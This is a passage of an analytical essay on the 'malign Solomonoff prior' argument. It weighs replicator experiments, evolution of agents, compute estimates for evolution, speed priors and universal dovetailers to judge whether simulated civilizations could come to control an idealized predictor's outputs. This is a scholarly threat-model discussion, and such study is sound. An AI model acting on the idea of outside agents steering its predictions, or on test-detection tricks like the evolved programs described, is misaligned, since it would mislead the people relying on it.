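In SUBLEQ, by contrast, no replicators arose from random programs in billions of executions, even though the language is computationally universal and replicators are possible in it. Its only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. The shortest replicator the researchers could write took 60 bytes. A variant of the language allowed one of 25 bytes, but that didn't arise by itself either. In both languages, a replicator often took over quickly when the researchers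 put one in the soup.

The SUBLEQ experiments were tiny by the standards of a universe program, so their failure to produce replicators is only weak evidence against Christiano's premise, even though simple laws are likely to resemble SUBLEQ more than Avida. If the 25-byte replicator needs every byte to be exactly right, it appears about once in 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, random programs. A universe program can specify a soup of 10¹⁰⁰ programs with very few extra bits, and that soup would contain about 10⁴⁰ of these replicators at the start. Many would be overwritten early on, but only one has to spread.

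*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes a soup of 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s. The first replicators copied two bytes at a time, using one instruction to load them and another to push them into the partner program's memory. Copying a whole program took a chain of these instruction pairs that filled all 32 bytes. Replicators that used LDIR, a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced the first kind.

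Cicala and colleagues then removed LDIR and two related instructions. A new kind of replicator appeared that copied one byte at a time in a loop. It took over much more slowly, and did so consistently only when programs that solved mathematical problems got more chances to interact. Without that reward, it hadn't finished taking over after ten million rounds. The early replicators didn't need LDIR, because the Z80's ordinary way of storing data happened to write into the partner program.

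### What the favourable rules cost

Under the universal prior, the instruction set counts toward a program's length, so we can estimate how many bits this help with copying adds. The brainfuck interpreter in binary lambda calculus is 829 bits long and handles eight commands, which is roughly 100 bits per command. At that rate, BFF's two copying instructions would add about 200 bits. The real figure could be much lower, because these instructions replace brainfuck's input and output commands, which an interpreter also has to handle.

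The soup also needs rules to store the programs, pair them up, stop those that run too long, and cut the results in half. These rules give every program its own processor and a partner to overwrite, and no program has to find energy or keep its parts together. A replicator in Life or in our physics lacks most of this help. Still, the rules are short. If they took a few hundred bits, a program for a whole BFF soup would be between 1,000 and 1,500 bits long, which is well within Xu's range but far above his central estimate.

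The shortest programs that produce replicators may have laws that make copying difficult and rely on enormous size to overcome this. In a small soup, replicators appear with BFF's copying instructions but not without them. In a soup as large as a universe program can specify, SUBLEQ's rarer replicators would appear too, and an interpreter for its one instruction could be shorter than one for BFF's ten. This works only if the first replicators can spread.

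## From replicators to goal-directed civilizations

Christiano and Xu rely on evolution to turn some of the spreading replicators into agents with goals, but they discuss this seventh link in the premise only briefly. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* calls evolution a simple regularity and argues that agents in a hospitable universe will expand their influence, because influence helps with almost any goal. Evolution is simple to state, but it can run for a very long time without producing complex agents. On Earth, almost three billion years passed between the first known bacteria and the first large animals.

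### What evolution needs

Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, list five conditions for Darwinian evolution:

- offspring inherit their parents' traits;
- offspring can differ from their parents;
- inherited traits affect how well an individual reproduces;
- individuals don't last forever, so new generations can replace old ones;
- space and resources are limited.

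Most hand-built replicators meet only some of these conditions. Langton's loops pass on their instructions, but every copy is identical and dead loops clog the grid. Von Neumann's machine can pass on changes to its tape, but nothing in its world changes the tape. In 2011 Yinusa and Nehaniv edited the tape themselves. Some edits ended the lineage, some were harmless, and some led to more complex descendants.

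A population can meet all five conditions and still never become complex. Researchers call a process open-ended evolution if it keeps producing new adaptive structures with no built-in limit on their diversity or complexity, though *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers haven't fully agreed on a definition. Experiments suggest that growing complexity also requires a varied environment, replicators with room for functions besides copying, and parts that still work after small changes.

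### A complex function in Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested whether programs in Avida could evolve a logic function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida's only logic instruction outputs a 0 if both inputs are 1, and a 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five uses of that instruction, plus others to move the data. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions, and there are about 8 × 10²⁶ sequences of that length.

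Each population began with 3,600 copies of a replicator that couldn't perform any logic function, and ran for about 16,000 generations. A program that performed one of nine functions received extra processing time, which let it copy itself faster. The speed-up ranged from a factor of 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for EQU. The researchers then repeated the experiment with some of the rewards removed.

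| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

With all nine rewards, each population tested about 12 million different programs on average. With only EQU rewarded, populations tested about 21 million and never found it. No particular simpler function was necessary, but some simpler functions had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve.

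The route could also include setbacks. In one population that the researchers traced in detail, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent. The 110th change had disabled a simpler function and more than halved the program's fitness. When the researchers reversed the 110th change, EQU stopped working.

These results support Xu's view that evolution can build complicated abilities without much luck, provided the environment rewards intermediate steps. In Avida, the researchers supplied those rewards. They answer the charge that they "stacked the deck" by saying that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a fair defence of the theory, but Christiano's premise also requires simple universes to provide such steps without a researcher's help.

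### Variety between environments

Cicala and colleagues found that variety can matter a lot in a soup of Z80 programs. They divided about 524,000 programs among 32 grids and gave each grid a different polynomial to calculate. Programs that calculated it correctly got more chances to interact. When the grids never exchanged programs, the populations solved nothing harder than linear functions. When 5% of pairings could join programs from any two grids, solutions to easy problems spread and became starting points for harder ones, including cubics. Raising that share to 50% led the populations to solve fewer problems.

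The researchers then devoted the entire population to a single problem, 32 times as many programs as before, but these isolated populations solved at most 15 of the simplest problems. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. A larger population therefore didn't make up for the lack of variety, although a factor of 32 is tiny compared with the sizes a universe program can specify.

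In a minority of runs, programs evolved to act differently in different situations. One memory register usually held a non-zero number during a test, but always held zero when two programs interacted. The programs used this difference to stop early during tests, which raised their chance of interacting. This behavior is very basic and still a long way from that of agents that can study their own physics, and the 32-byte limit on each program leaves little room for anything more elaborate.

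### Evolution inside a cellular automaton

In Avida and the Z80 soup, the computer keeps every program separate and gives it a processor. Hiroki Sayama's evoloops, published in 1999, evolve without that help. They descend from Langton's loops and run in an automaton with the same neighbourhood but nine states instead of eight.

Sayama made two main changes to Langton's law. A loop that gets into a situation the law doesn't otherwise cover now dissolves, which frees its space for others. Many collisions now alter a loop's instructions without destroying it, and its offspring inherit the alterations. Loops that reproduce faster then displace slower ones, although the law has no rules about individuals or fitness. The law is deterministic, so the same starting state always leads to the same evolutionary history. With a slightly revised law, loops arose from a starting state that contained no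 replicators.

Evoloops show that a local, deterministic law can support natural selection, but their law is not especially short. Its full table takes about 47,500 bits if the law treats rotated arrangements of cells alike, as Langton's does. The shortest description is probably much smaller, but some of it would specify the robustness that Sayama designed into the law.

The loops evolved towards the smallest workable size. Their genes kept changing long afterwards, and later studies found far more variety than the first observers had noticed. But no loop developed anything like a nervous system. Sayama and Nehaniv report that nearly all such systems end up with one or a few dominant species. Changing environments may delay this, but it isn't clear whether they can prevent it indefinitely.

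*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) describes a simpler model with no fixed limit on complexity. Connected groups of cells on a grid compete in pairs. Each group is scored by a hash function, which turns any pattern into an apparently random number. The higher-scoring group replaces the other with a copy of itself, with occasional errors. Larger groups have more possible variants, so there is nearly always a better-scoring pattern to find.

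On grids up to 300 cells wide, new patterns kept appearing for 20,000 steps, but the typical group stayed at two or three cells. On grids 320 to 400 cells wide, 50% to 70% of runs ended with one enormous structure that did most of the copying and filled about 65% of the grid. These structures won because of their size rather than their score. The computer chose competitors by picking cells at random, so it picked large groups more often.

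So a world can produce endless novelty without becoming more complex, or produce ever larger structures with little variety. In these runs, any two groups on the grid could compete, even if they were far apart, which a local law wouldn't allow. In separate runs on a smaller grid, Horiguchi and Sayama got more diversity by restricting contests to nearby groups and sometimes making the result depend on which two groups competed. A runaway structure still appeared in one of those runs, so runaway growth doesn't require grid-wide contests.

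### What evolved more than once on Earth

Earth is the only place where evolution is known to have produced a civilization. The best evidence that it could happen elsewhere is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reports that eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times. At least four lineages besides animals evolved complex multicellular bodies. Crows and octopuses both use tools, although their last common ancestor was presumably a tiny worm.

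Convergence makes it likely that evolution will often produce clever animals once animals exist. It is weak evidence about earlier steps, because crows, octopuses and humans inherited the same genetic code and the same complex type of cell. It also doesn't show that animals that use tools are likely to build a civilization. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) found a threshold in its simulations beyond which technology could grow without an obvious limit. Near the threshold, this growth was sometimes extremely rare and late, partly because scarce resources hid the advantages of expanding.

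### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of human evolution suggests intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than a star like the Sun ages, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be a coincidence, since biology and the burning of hydrogen seem unrelated. Carter therefore favoured the view that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than the time available. In that case, most planets never produce it, and those that do tend to produce it late.

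In this model, a hard step is a necessary event whose average waiting time is much longer than a planet's habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the average completion time on the rare planets that succeed:

average time / habitable period = n / (n + 1).

With one hard step, success is equally likely at any time, so on average it comes halfway through the habitable period. More steps push it later. If Earth has used about 5 billion of its 6 billion habitable years, the fraction used is 5/6, which corresponds to five hard steps. The steps should also be about a billion years apart on average. Carter considers 4 to 8 steps reasonable, and prefers five if all happened on Earth or six if life began on Mars. His six candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesizing bacteria,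 cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and civilization.

The formula might let us infer the number of hard steps from their timing, but not how hard they were or how rare success is. Suppose a planet has 6 billion years to complete five steps in order, and each takes 100 billion years on average. The chance of success is about one in 160 million, or 27 bits. If each step takes 10 trillion years instead, the chance falls to about one in 1.5 × 10¹⁸, or 60 bits. In both cases, planets that succeed complete the fifth step, on average, about five-sixths of the way through the 6 billion years.

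Mills and colleagues question whether human evolution required any highly improbable steps. They suggest that some steps were impossible until Earth's surface changed, for instance by gaining oxygen. Humans would then have appeared late because suitable conditions did, even if evolution responded quickly each time conditions changed.

The reassessment also argues that an event can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, or the first to succeed may have taken all the available space. It may also have changed the planet so much that no other lineage could follow. Plants and algae, for example, can photosynthesize because an ancestor absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago. This looked unique until biologists recognized that an amoeba had done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species of that amoeba are known,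 and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have learned of the second case.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, says that three to nine hard steps explain four of the main facts about life's history reasonably well. It adds that fewer steps would be enough if delays took up some of the time. Hard steps and environmental delays could therefore both have played a part, and Earth's history alone may not show how much each contributed.

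### Why our own existence is weak evidence

A selection effect makes it harder to judge how often evolution produces civilizations, because observers can only find themselves where observers evolved. Suppose the universe has 10²⁴ habitable planets. On one theory, a tenth of them produce a civilization, and on another, only one in 10²⁰ does. Under both theories, civilizations exist, and each finds that evolution succeeded on its own planet. The fact that we evolved therefore doesn't show which theory is right, unless we are more likely to exist in a universe with more observers, an assumption that philosophers dispute.

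Octopus eyes and crows' tools are better evidence, because humans would exist without them. Evidence of life that began independently on another planet would be even better, because it would be relevant to the origin of life itself.

### What an endless universe guarantees

A universe program can specify an enormous world. If every region of that world has the same non-zero chance of producing agents, they will almost certainly evolve somewhere in it, which is enough for the existence reading of the premise.

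Time is a less reliable substitute for space, because a world's chance of producing agents might change over time. If the chance is one in 1,000 in the first billion years and halves every billion years after that, the total chance is less than one in 500, even if the world runs forever. A world that settles into ash or equilibrium might behave like this.

Agents may still be rare even if their chance of arising is non-zero. If a region the size of our observable universe contains one civilization, and it never leaves its Earth-sized planet, it occupies about one part in 10⁶⁰ of the region, and a pointer to it would need about 198 bits. If it spreads through half the region, the pointer needs only one bit. Whether civilizations expand can therefore matter more than how often they arise.

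Even if agents have a non-zero chance of appearing, they may not appear early. Xu notes that agents in Life couldn't control a cell's earliest states, which precede the agents. He answers that a program can start reading at some very late time, since large numbers can have short descriptions. But this helps only if agents still control the relevant places at that time.

### Whether agents end up in control

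Christiano's claim that agents would eventually control most of a hospitable universe has some arithmetic in its favour. Suppose civilizations start at random on an endless plane, at a rate of r per cell per step, and each spreads at a speed of v cells per step without ever stopping. The chance that a given cell is still free after T steps is

e^(−πrv²T³/3).

If r is only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and v is 0.1, civilizations will have reached about 65% of the plane after 10³⁴ steps. After twice as many steps, they will have reached all but about one cell in 4,000. So if civilizations can keep expanding and hold what they reach, their rarity only delays their spread across the plane.

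In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of model for our universe. They start from Carter's rule that the chance of success grows as tⁿ, so with six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars last far longer than the Sun, so most civilizations should appear far in the future, and humans seem surprisingly early.

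Their explanation is that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40% to 50% of it. We don't see these civilizations because they expand at nearly the speed of light, so their light would reach us only shortly before they did.

The model assumes that these civilizations expand and never die out unless others displace them, so it can't show that real ones would. It also depends on the number of hard steps, because humans don't look especially early if there are fewer than three and no planets stay habitable for more than 50 billion years.

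Physics could prevent agents from taking control in several ways. In our universe, accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the gaps between civilizations may never close. In Life, ash could block agents from spreading. To stay in control, agents must also store information and usable energy. Under a reversible law, a world that starts with low entropy eventually runs down, so a program that reads from it too late will find equilibrium. Life has no energy problem, but its patterns are fragile, so agents there would have to keep repairing damage.

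Goal-directed agents would also need to defend themselves against other replicators, including their own descendants. Evolution favours whatever spreads best, which may not be the most intelligent. Evoloops became smaller, and the giant structures in Hash Chemistry won by taking up space. A universe full of fast, simple replicators would look much like the one Christiano describes, but without the agents. Intelligent agents might outcompete such replicators by planning ahead, though no experiment has produced agents that can do this.

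### Movement and conservation laws

Some participants in the LessWrong debate doubt that automata such as Life could favour intelligence. One argued that in nearly every cellular automaton, a pattern can't easily change its speed in a controlled way. Our laws of physics are the same for objects moving at any steady speed, so a push can make an animal move faster without changing how its body works. But a glider in Life travels at one fixed speed, and a faster pattern needs a different design.

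Another participant replied that brains and AI systems compute without any built-in notion of velocity. The first participant answered that intelligence may be possible without controlled movement but still not be worth evolving. Animals move through changing surroundings and are usually more intelligent than plants, which mostly stay in place and so have simpler relations with their neighbours.

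The comparison suggests an obstacle that could be overcome. Life has patterns that travel, and a universal constructor could build ones that travel in different directions. A colony of stationary machines could therefore send out scouts or messages, although evolution would first have to produce such machines.

Conservation laws might matter for a related reason. In Life, live cells can appear without using anything up, so replicators compete mainly for space. If matter or energy is limited, organisms also have to find, store and defend it, which could favor memory and planning. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) studies evolution in a continuous automaton that conserves mass, so researchers can build such a limit into an artificial world. If intelligence requires laws of this kind, they may add few bits to the program. A reversible block rule like Critters takes only about 26 more bits to specify than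 Life's rule.

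## The running time of evolution and why the prior ignores it

On Earth, evolution took about four billion years to produce a civilization. A universe program can't skip any of that time, because it computes a world's history step by step. No real computer could run anywhere near that many steps, but the number of steps doesn't affect the program's weight under the universal prior.

### How much computation evolution took

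Most estimates come from AI forecasters who wanted to know how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution until it produced a human-level mind. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimate that there are 10²⁵ neurons in all animals. They allow for 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, and multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating a neuron for one second takes about one arithmetic operation in the most abstract models and about 10¹⁰ in the most detailed ones.

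They calculate that a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to get through a billion years of this in one year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. The low end should probably be nearer 3 × 10⁴¹, since simulating 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years takes that many operations even at one per second for each neuron.

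Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumes that the average ancestor was much like a nematode, a tiny worm. About 10²¹ such animals are alive at any time, and each nervous system performs about 10,000 operations per second. That makes 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ operations over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons appeared. Cotra notes that this may be too low, because it leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and because simulating the DNA of animals with very few neurons could take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

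Both estimates also leave out bodies and surroundings. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, agrees that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, but disputes how Cotra estimates the computation required. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain that Sempere's objection concerns the missing environment. Sempere's lowest estimate for the environment is 5 × 10²⁷ operations, too few to change Cotra's total. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to improve on Sempere's figures and gave up, partly because nature doesn't produce an environment by performing operations.

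Another approach is based on energy rather than organisms. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, the Landauer limit, and Earth can radiate only so much energy each year. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* uses these facts to cap the computation that could have taken place on Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt credit the approach to Ege Erdil and calculate a limit of 10⁴⁵ operations. They consider it too generous, because organisms don't compute that efficiently. The same energy would allow 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations at the efficiency of a human brain, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of a whole human body.

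*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that Cotra's figure may be far too low. The highest figure in Ahuja and Schmidt's review is 10⁶⁰, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. That simulation comes closest to what a universe program does. Such a program applies one law to all matter, including oceans, rocks and distant galaxies where nothing ever lives, rather than updating a list of neurons.

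For a whole universe, there is a limit from physics. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, starts from a theorem that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. One kilogram of matter could therefore perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ per second. Adding up all the matter within the observable universe, over its whole history, gives

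number of operations ≈ (t / t_P)²,

where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time. Lloyd ignores small numerical factors throughout and arrives at about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits.

This is the most computation that all the matter in the universe could have performed. A quantum computer would need at least this much to simulate the universe accurately, and a Turing machine, which is not a quantum computer, could need vastly more.

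### Why none of this affects the weight

A program's weight, 2^−ℓ(p), depends on its length ℓ(p) but not on how many steps it runs. A 100-bit program that runs for 10¹²⁰ steps therefore has 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit program that finishes at once.

The universal prior ignores running time because it is meant for learning from any computable source of data, however slow. Its error bound depends only on the length of the source's description. A prior that favoured fast programs would be worse for learning from slow sources.

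*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that this notion of simplicity is unintuitive, because a program that repeats something an enormous number of times can be shorter than one that repeats it less often. A loop that runs 2⁴⁰⁰ times needs only about a dozen bits for the number of repeats, while one that runs 7,394,512,068 times needs about 33. Xu similarly thinks a program that simulates the whole universe is probably shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because the universe began in a simpler state.

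The prior also does not penalize a program for the computation it uses on failed attempts. Shulman and Bostrom describe a pessimistic scenario in which human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. A program that computes enough planets to overcome those odds may be only a few bits longer than one that computes a single galaxy.

### Priors that charge for time

Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that counts time as well as length. It is usually written Kt:

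Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ T(p)], over all programs p with U(p) = x,

where T(p) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

The speed prior turns this idea into a probability distribution. In the form that most of the LessWrong debate assumes, it divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p) / T(p), summed over programs whose output begins with x.

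The largest term in the sum belongs to the program with the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ T(p).

Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version, from 2002, is slightly different. It tosses a coin until heads comes up, doubling a time limit with each toss. It then runs a program made of random bits, halving the limit each time the program reads another bit. A program of length ℓ that needs T steps can finish only if the limit began at 2^ℓ × T or more, which has a chance of about 2^(−ℓ)/T. The program's bits must also come up, which has a chance of 2^(−ℓ). The program's weight is therefore about 2^(−2ℓ)/T, which penalizes length twice and time once.

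The table converts the estimates of evolution's running time into bits under Kt.

| Estimate | What it counts | Operations | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Earth's energy, used as efficiently as by a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 134 |
| Cotra | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 136 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | All neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 128 to 171 |
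| Erdil | Earth's energy, used at the Landauer limit | 10⁴⁵ | 149 |
| Molecular simulation | Every molecule on Earth | 10⁶⁰ | 199 |
| Lloyd | All matter in the observable universe | 10¹²⁰ | 399 |

The conversion treats each operation as one step of the machine. A Turing machine that moves back and forth along its tape would take more steps, but even squaring the number of steps only doubles the number of bits.

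### What a time penalty does to universe programs

The 100-bit program that runs for 10¹²⁰ steps has a Kt complexity of 499 bits. If the 110-bit program takes 1,000 steps, its Kt complexity is 120 bits. Kt therefore gives the fast program about 10¹¹⁴ times the weight of the slow one, whereas the slow one had about 1,000 times the weight of the fast one when only length counted.

At a rough guess, a program for a universe like ours would be 1,000 bits long, and a time penalty based on Lloyd's figure would raise the total to about 1,400. That is still well within Xu's range of up to 8,000 bits. But a program's weight matters only relative to other programs that fit the same data, and the time penalty applies to them too.

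Suppose the data come from a camera on Earth. A program that predicts them by simulating our physics from the Big Bang also runs for at least 10¹²⁰ steps, so its running-time penalty is at least the same 399 bits. If agents in another world used one in 10³⁰ of their world's steps to simulate our whole universe, the program simulating their world would take 10³⁰ times as long as a direct simulation. That would add only 100 bits to the penalty.

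Simulating only the Earth would save time, but probably not enough to be worthwhile. Going from 10¹²⁰ operations to 10⁶⁰ saves 199 bits. The program would then have to describe the young Earth, which would take far more than 199 bits.

Programs that predict without simulating a world gain the most. A program made of approximations and rules of thumb might finish within a few thousand steps, so it could be almost 400 bits longer than a full simulation and still have the same weight. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one person noted that a limit on running time will usually rule out our universe as a hypothesis, because it is "insanely compute inefficient." Another was fine with that, because most of science outside particle physics already consists of finding good approximations.

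Xu thinks the speed prior might reduce the weight of worlds with agents relative to other programs. The agents need time to take control of their world's output, work out the world's physics and simulate other worlds before the output predicts anything. He adds that a world whose agents are very fast might still dominate.

A time penalty also takes away much of the benefit of simulating a large universe. A 12,288-bit Life replicator would arise by chance only in a field of about 2¹²²⁸⁸ cells, and the universal prior barely penalizes a program for computing a field that large. Under Kt, updating every cell even once adds 12,288 bits, as many as writing the replicator into the starting state. In Shulman and Bostrom's pessimistic scenario, computing 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets would add at least 3,322 bits. Ahuja and Schmidt's review includes a milder version of this concern, Erdil's suggestion that evolution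 on Earth may have been unusually lucky. Allowing for that would raise Cotra's figure by up to a factor of a million, or 20 bits.

Quantum mechanics could make the penalty for universes like ours far larger. The known general methods for simulating n quantum bits on an ordinary computer take time exponential in n. With Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ bits, the running time could be around 2 to the power of 10⁹⁰, and the penalty about 10⁹⁰ bits. Approximations good enough for chemistry would avoid most of this increase, but they would make the program longer. Cellular automata don't have this difficulty, because each step takes a fixed amount of work per cell. A speed prior may therefore penalize universes like ours most heavily, though they are the only kind known to contain life.

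### Pointers to late times

Without a time penalty, a world can run for as long as evolution takes, but its read-out rule must still specify a time when agents exist. The length of that specification depends on the number of ticks of the world's own clock, which is smaller than the number of operations because each tick updates the whole world.

Specifying a typical tick t takes about log₂(t) bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. If each tick is a Planck time, a typical moment in our universe's history takes slightly more than 200 bits. Some ticks take far fewer, such as tick 2²⁰³, which comes later than the present but needs only 8 bits for the exponent plus a short instruction. Such ticks are rare, since fewer than one in 1,000 of the first 2⁴⁰⁰ ticks can have a description shorter than 390 bits.

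Wyeth's post describes several obstacles for a world whose agents want to influence the prior by simulating other worlds. One, which he credits the researcher Abram Demski with noticing, is that pointers to very late times may be too complicated, so evolution would probably have to happen fairly quickly. Wyeth adds that simple solutions seem to fail. For example, a program could wait until intelligent life appears, but it would then have to contain a definition of intelligence, which it could use to point directly to observers in our world without involving any other agents.

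How serious the worry is depends on how long the agents last. If they are present from tick t for a period of d ticks, any moment in that period will do, so the pointer can give the leading binary digits of a suitable number and fill in the rest with zeros. This takes roughly

log₂(t/d) + log₂(log₂ t) bits,

where the first term locates the period and the second gives the size of the number. The first term drops to about zero if d is as large as t.

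Human civilization has lasted about 10,000 of the universe's 13.8 billion years. A program needs about 20 bits to locate that period and 8 more to specify its length, far fewer than the 200 bits needed to locate a typical single moment. Locating a particular simulation that ran for one day in the trillionth year would take about 48 bits, plus the bits for its length. Demski's worry is therefore strongest when the agents, or the simulations that matter, exist only briefly.

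If agents hold a region for good, their late arrival adds little to the number of bits needed to specify a time when they control it. There is a power of two between any t and 2t, so if they keep control for as long again as their world has already existed, that period includes at least one time with a very short description. Suppose they hold the region from tick 2²¹⁰ until their world runs down at tick 2⁵⁰⁰. Of the 512 powers of two with an exponent of up to 9 bits, 291 fall within that period. A random choice among the 512 would pick one of these with probability above one half, so their late arrival adds less than one bit.

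Christiano makes a similar reply in the comments on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. He imagines an extremely long-lived civilization that targets read-out rules it can still control, including some that start only at extremely late times. It keeps writing its chosen sequences indefinitely, in many different ways. A camera on the early Earth comes sooner in history, but he considers that advantage very small. Xu also credits him with the point that rival programs, such as one that predicts what someone on Earth will type next, have to specify a late starting time too.

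The agents wouldn't know which time a program uses, but they would have to start their sequence at that time. It helps them that simple times are scarce. For example, there are only 400 powers of two from tick 2 to tick 2⁴⁰⁰. Wyeth shows with a counting argument that times with short descriptions eventually become infrequent, though he notes that description length grows very slowly.

The reply fails if the agents die out or lose control before the first of these times with short descriptions. It also depends on the prior ignoring running time. Under Kt, a program that reads its world at tick 2⁵⁰⁰ must run for at least 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, which adds at least 500 bits to its complexity, however short the description of that number is.

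## Programs that run every universe at once

The universal prior doesn't depend on running time, so a short program can compute many universes without losing weight. A universal dovetailer runs every program by giving each in turn a few more steps. If any program computes a world in which civilizations evolve, the dovetailer computes that world too. This argument seems to prove Christiano's premise without any cosmology or biology, but only on the existence reading.

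### How the dovetailer works

A program can't run all programs one after another, starting with the shortest, because if the first never halts, the second never starts. It also can't leave out just the programs that never halt, as Marchal (2004) explains in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*. Suppose a programming language could express every calculation that always finishes, and nothing else. We could list its programs as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and define a function g whose value at n is Pₙ(n) + 1. Calculating g always finishes, so some program on the list, say P₇, must do it. But then P₇(7) would equal P₇(7) + 1, which is impossible. A program that runs everything that halts must therefore also run programs that don't, without waiting for them to finish.

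The dovetailer avoids waiting by working in rounds. In each round it starts one new program and runs one more step of every program it has already started. The table follows the schedule Ord describes in *How to simulate everything (all at once)*. In this example, program 2 halts after two steps, and the dovetailer skips it from then on.

| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
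| 1 | step 1 | | | |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | | |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 (halts) | step 1 | |
| 4 | step 4 | skipped | step 2 | step 1 |

The dovetailer runs step n of program k in round n + k − 1, and by the end of that round it has run fewer than (n + k)²/2 steps in total. It therefore reaches the millionth step of program 1,000 within about 501 billion steps. A program that never halts takes up one step in every round once it starts, but the other programs still run their own steps.

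### Where the idea came from

Dovetailing was first used to solve problems. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin proved that every problem whose solutions are easy to check has an algorithm as fast as any other, up to a constant factor and an added time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm, now called Levin search, runs all programs side by side and checks their answers. An ℓ-bit program gets a 2^−ℓ share of the time. If the best program for a problem is 20 bits long, Levin search takes about a million times as long as that program, however large the problem.

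Schmidhuber (1997) applied dovetailing to universes in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*. He argued that computing all universes takes less information than computing one chosen arbitrarily, because the program that runs them all is very short and most individual histories have no short description. Marchal named the universal dovetailer and used it to argue that if a computer could replace a human brain, physics must follow from the psychology of machines. He posted a version of the argument to an internet mailing list as *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)* (2000).

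Ord calls essentially the same program the Complete Turing Machine. He points out that it sorts every list of numbers by every possible method. It also runs the Game of Life, chess games and a copy of itself.

### Containing a universe and giving it weight

The dovetailer makes the existence reading true if some program, however long, produces a civilization, and one does if our universe is computable. A universal machine for binary lambda calculus takes 232 bits, so a few hundred bits are probably enough for a dovetailer. Even if the simplest universe with life took a billion bits to describe, this short program would contain it. It would also contain every barren universe and every program that loops or prints noise.

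To have any effect on predictions, the dovetailer needs a read-out rule. Suppose the rule copies whatever one sub-program p prints. The whole program then consists of the dovetailer and the copying instructions, which take c bits, followed by a name for p. The simplest general name for p is p itself, which marks its own end and takes ℓ(p) bits. The combined weight of all such programs whose output begins with x is

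Σ 2^−(c + ℓ(p)) = 2^−c × Σ 2^−ℓ(p) = 2^−c × M(x),

where both sums cover every program p whose output begins with x. Going through the dovetailer therefore reproduces the universal prior, with every probability multiplied by the same constant.

For example, suppose c is 50 bits, which is probably too low, and that a 300-bit program computes a universe with civilizations while a 310-bit program computes a barren one. By themselves, the programs have weights of 2⁻³⁰⁰ and 2⁻³¹⁰, a ratio of 1,024. Through the dovetailer they take 350 and 360 bits, and the ratio is still 1,024. Programs that use the dovetailer supply 2⁻⁵⁰ of the probability of every output, less than one part in 10¹⁵, whether or not civilizations influenced that output. A universe that takes a billion bits gets a weight of 2^−1,000,000,050 through the dovetailer, which is less than the 2^−1,000,000,000 it has by itself.

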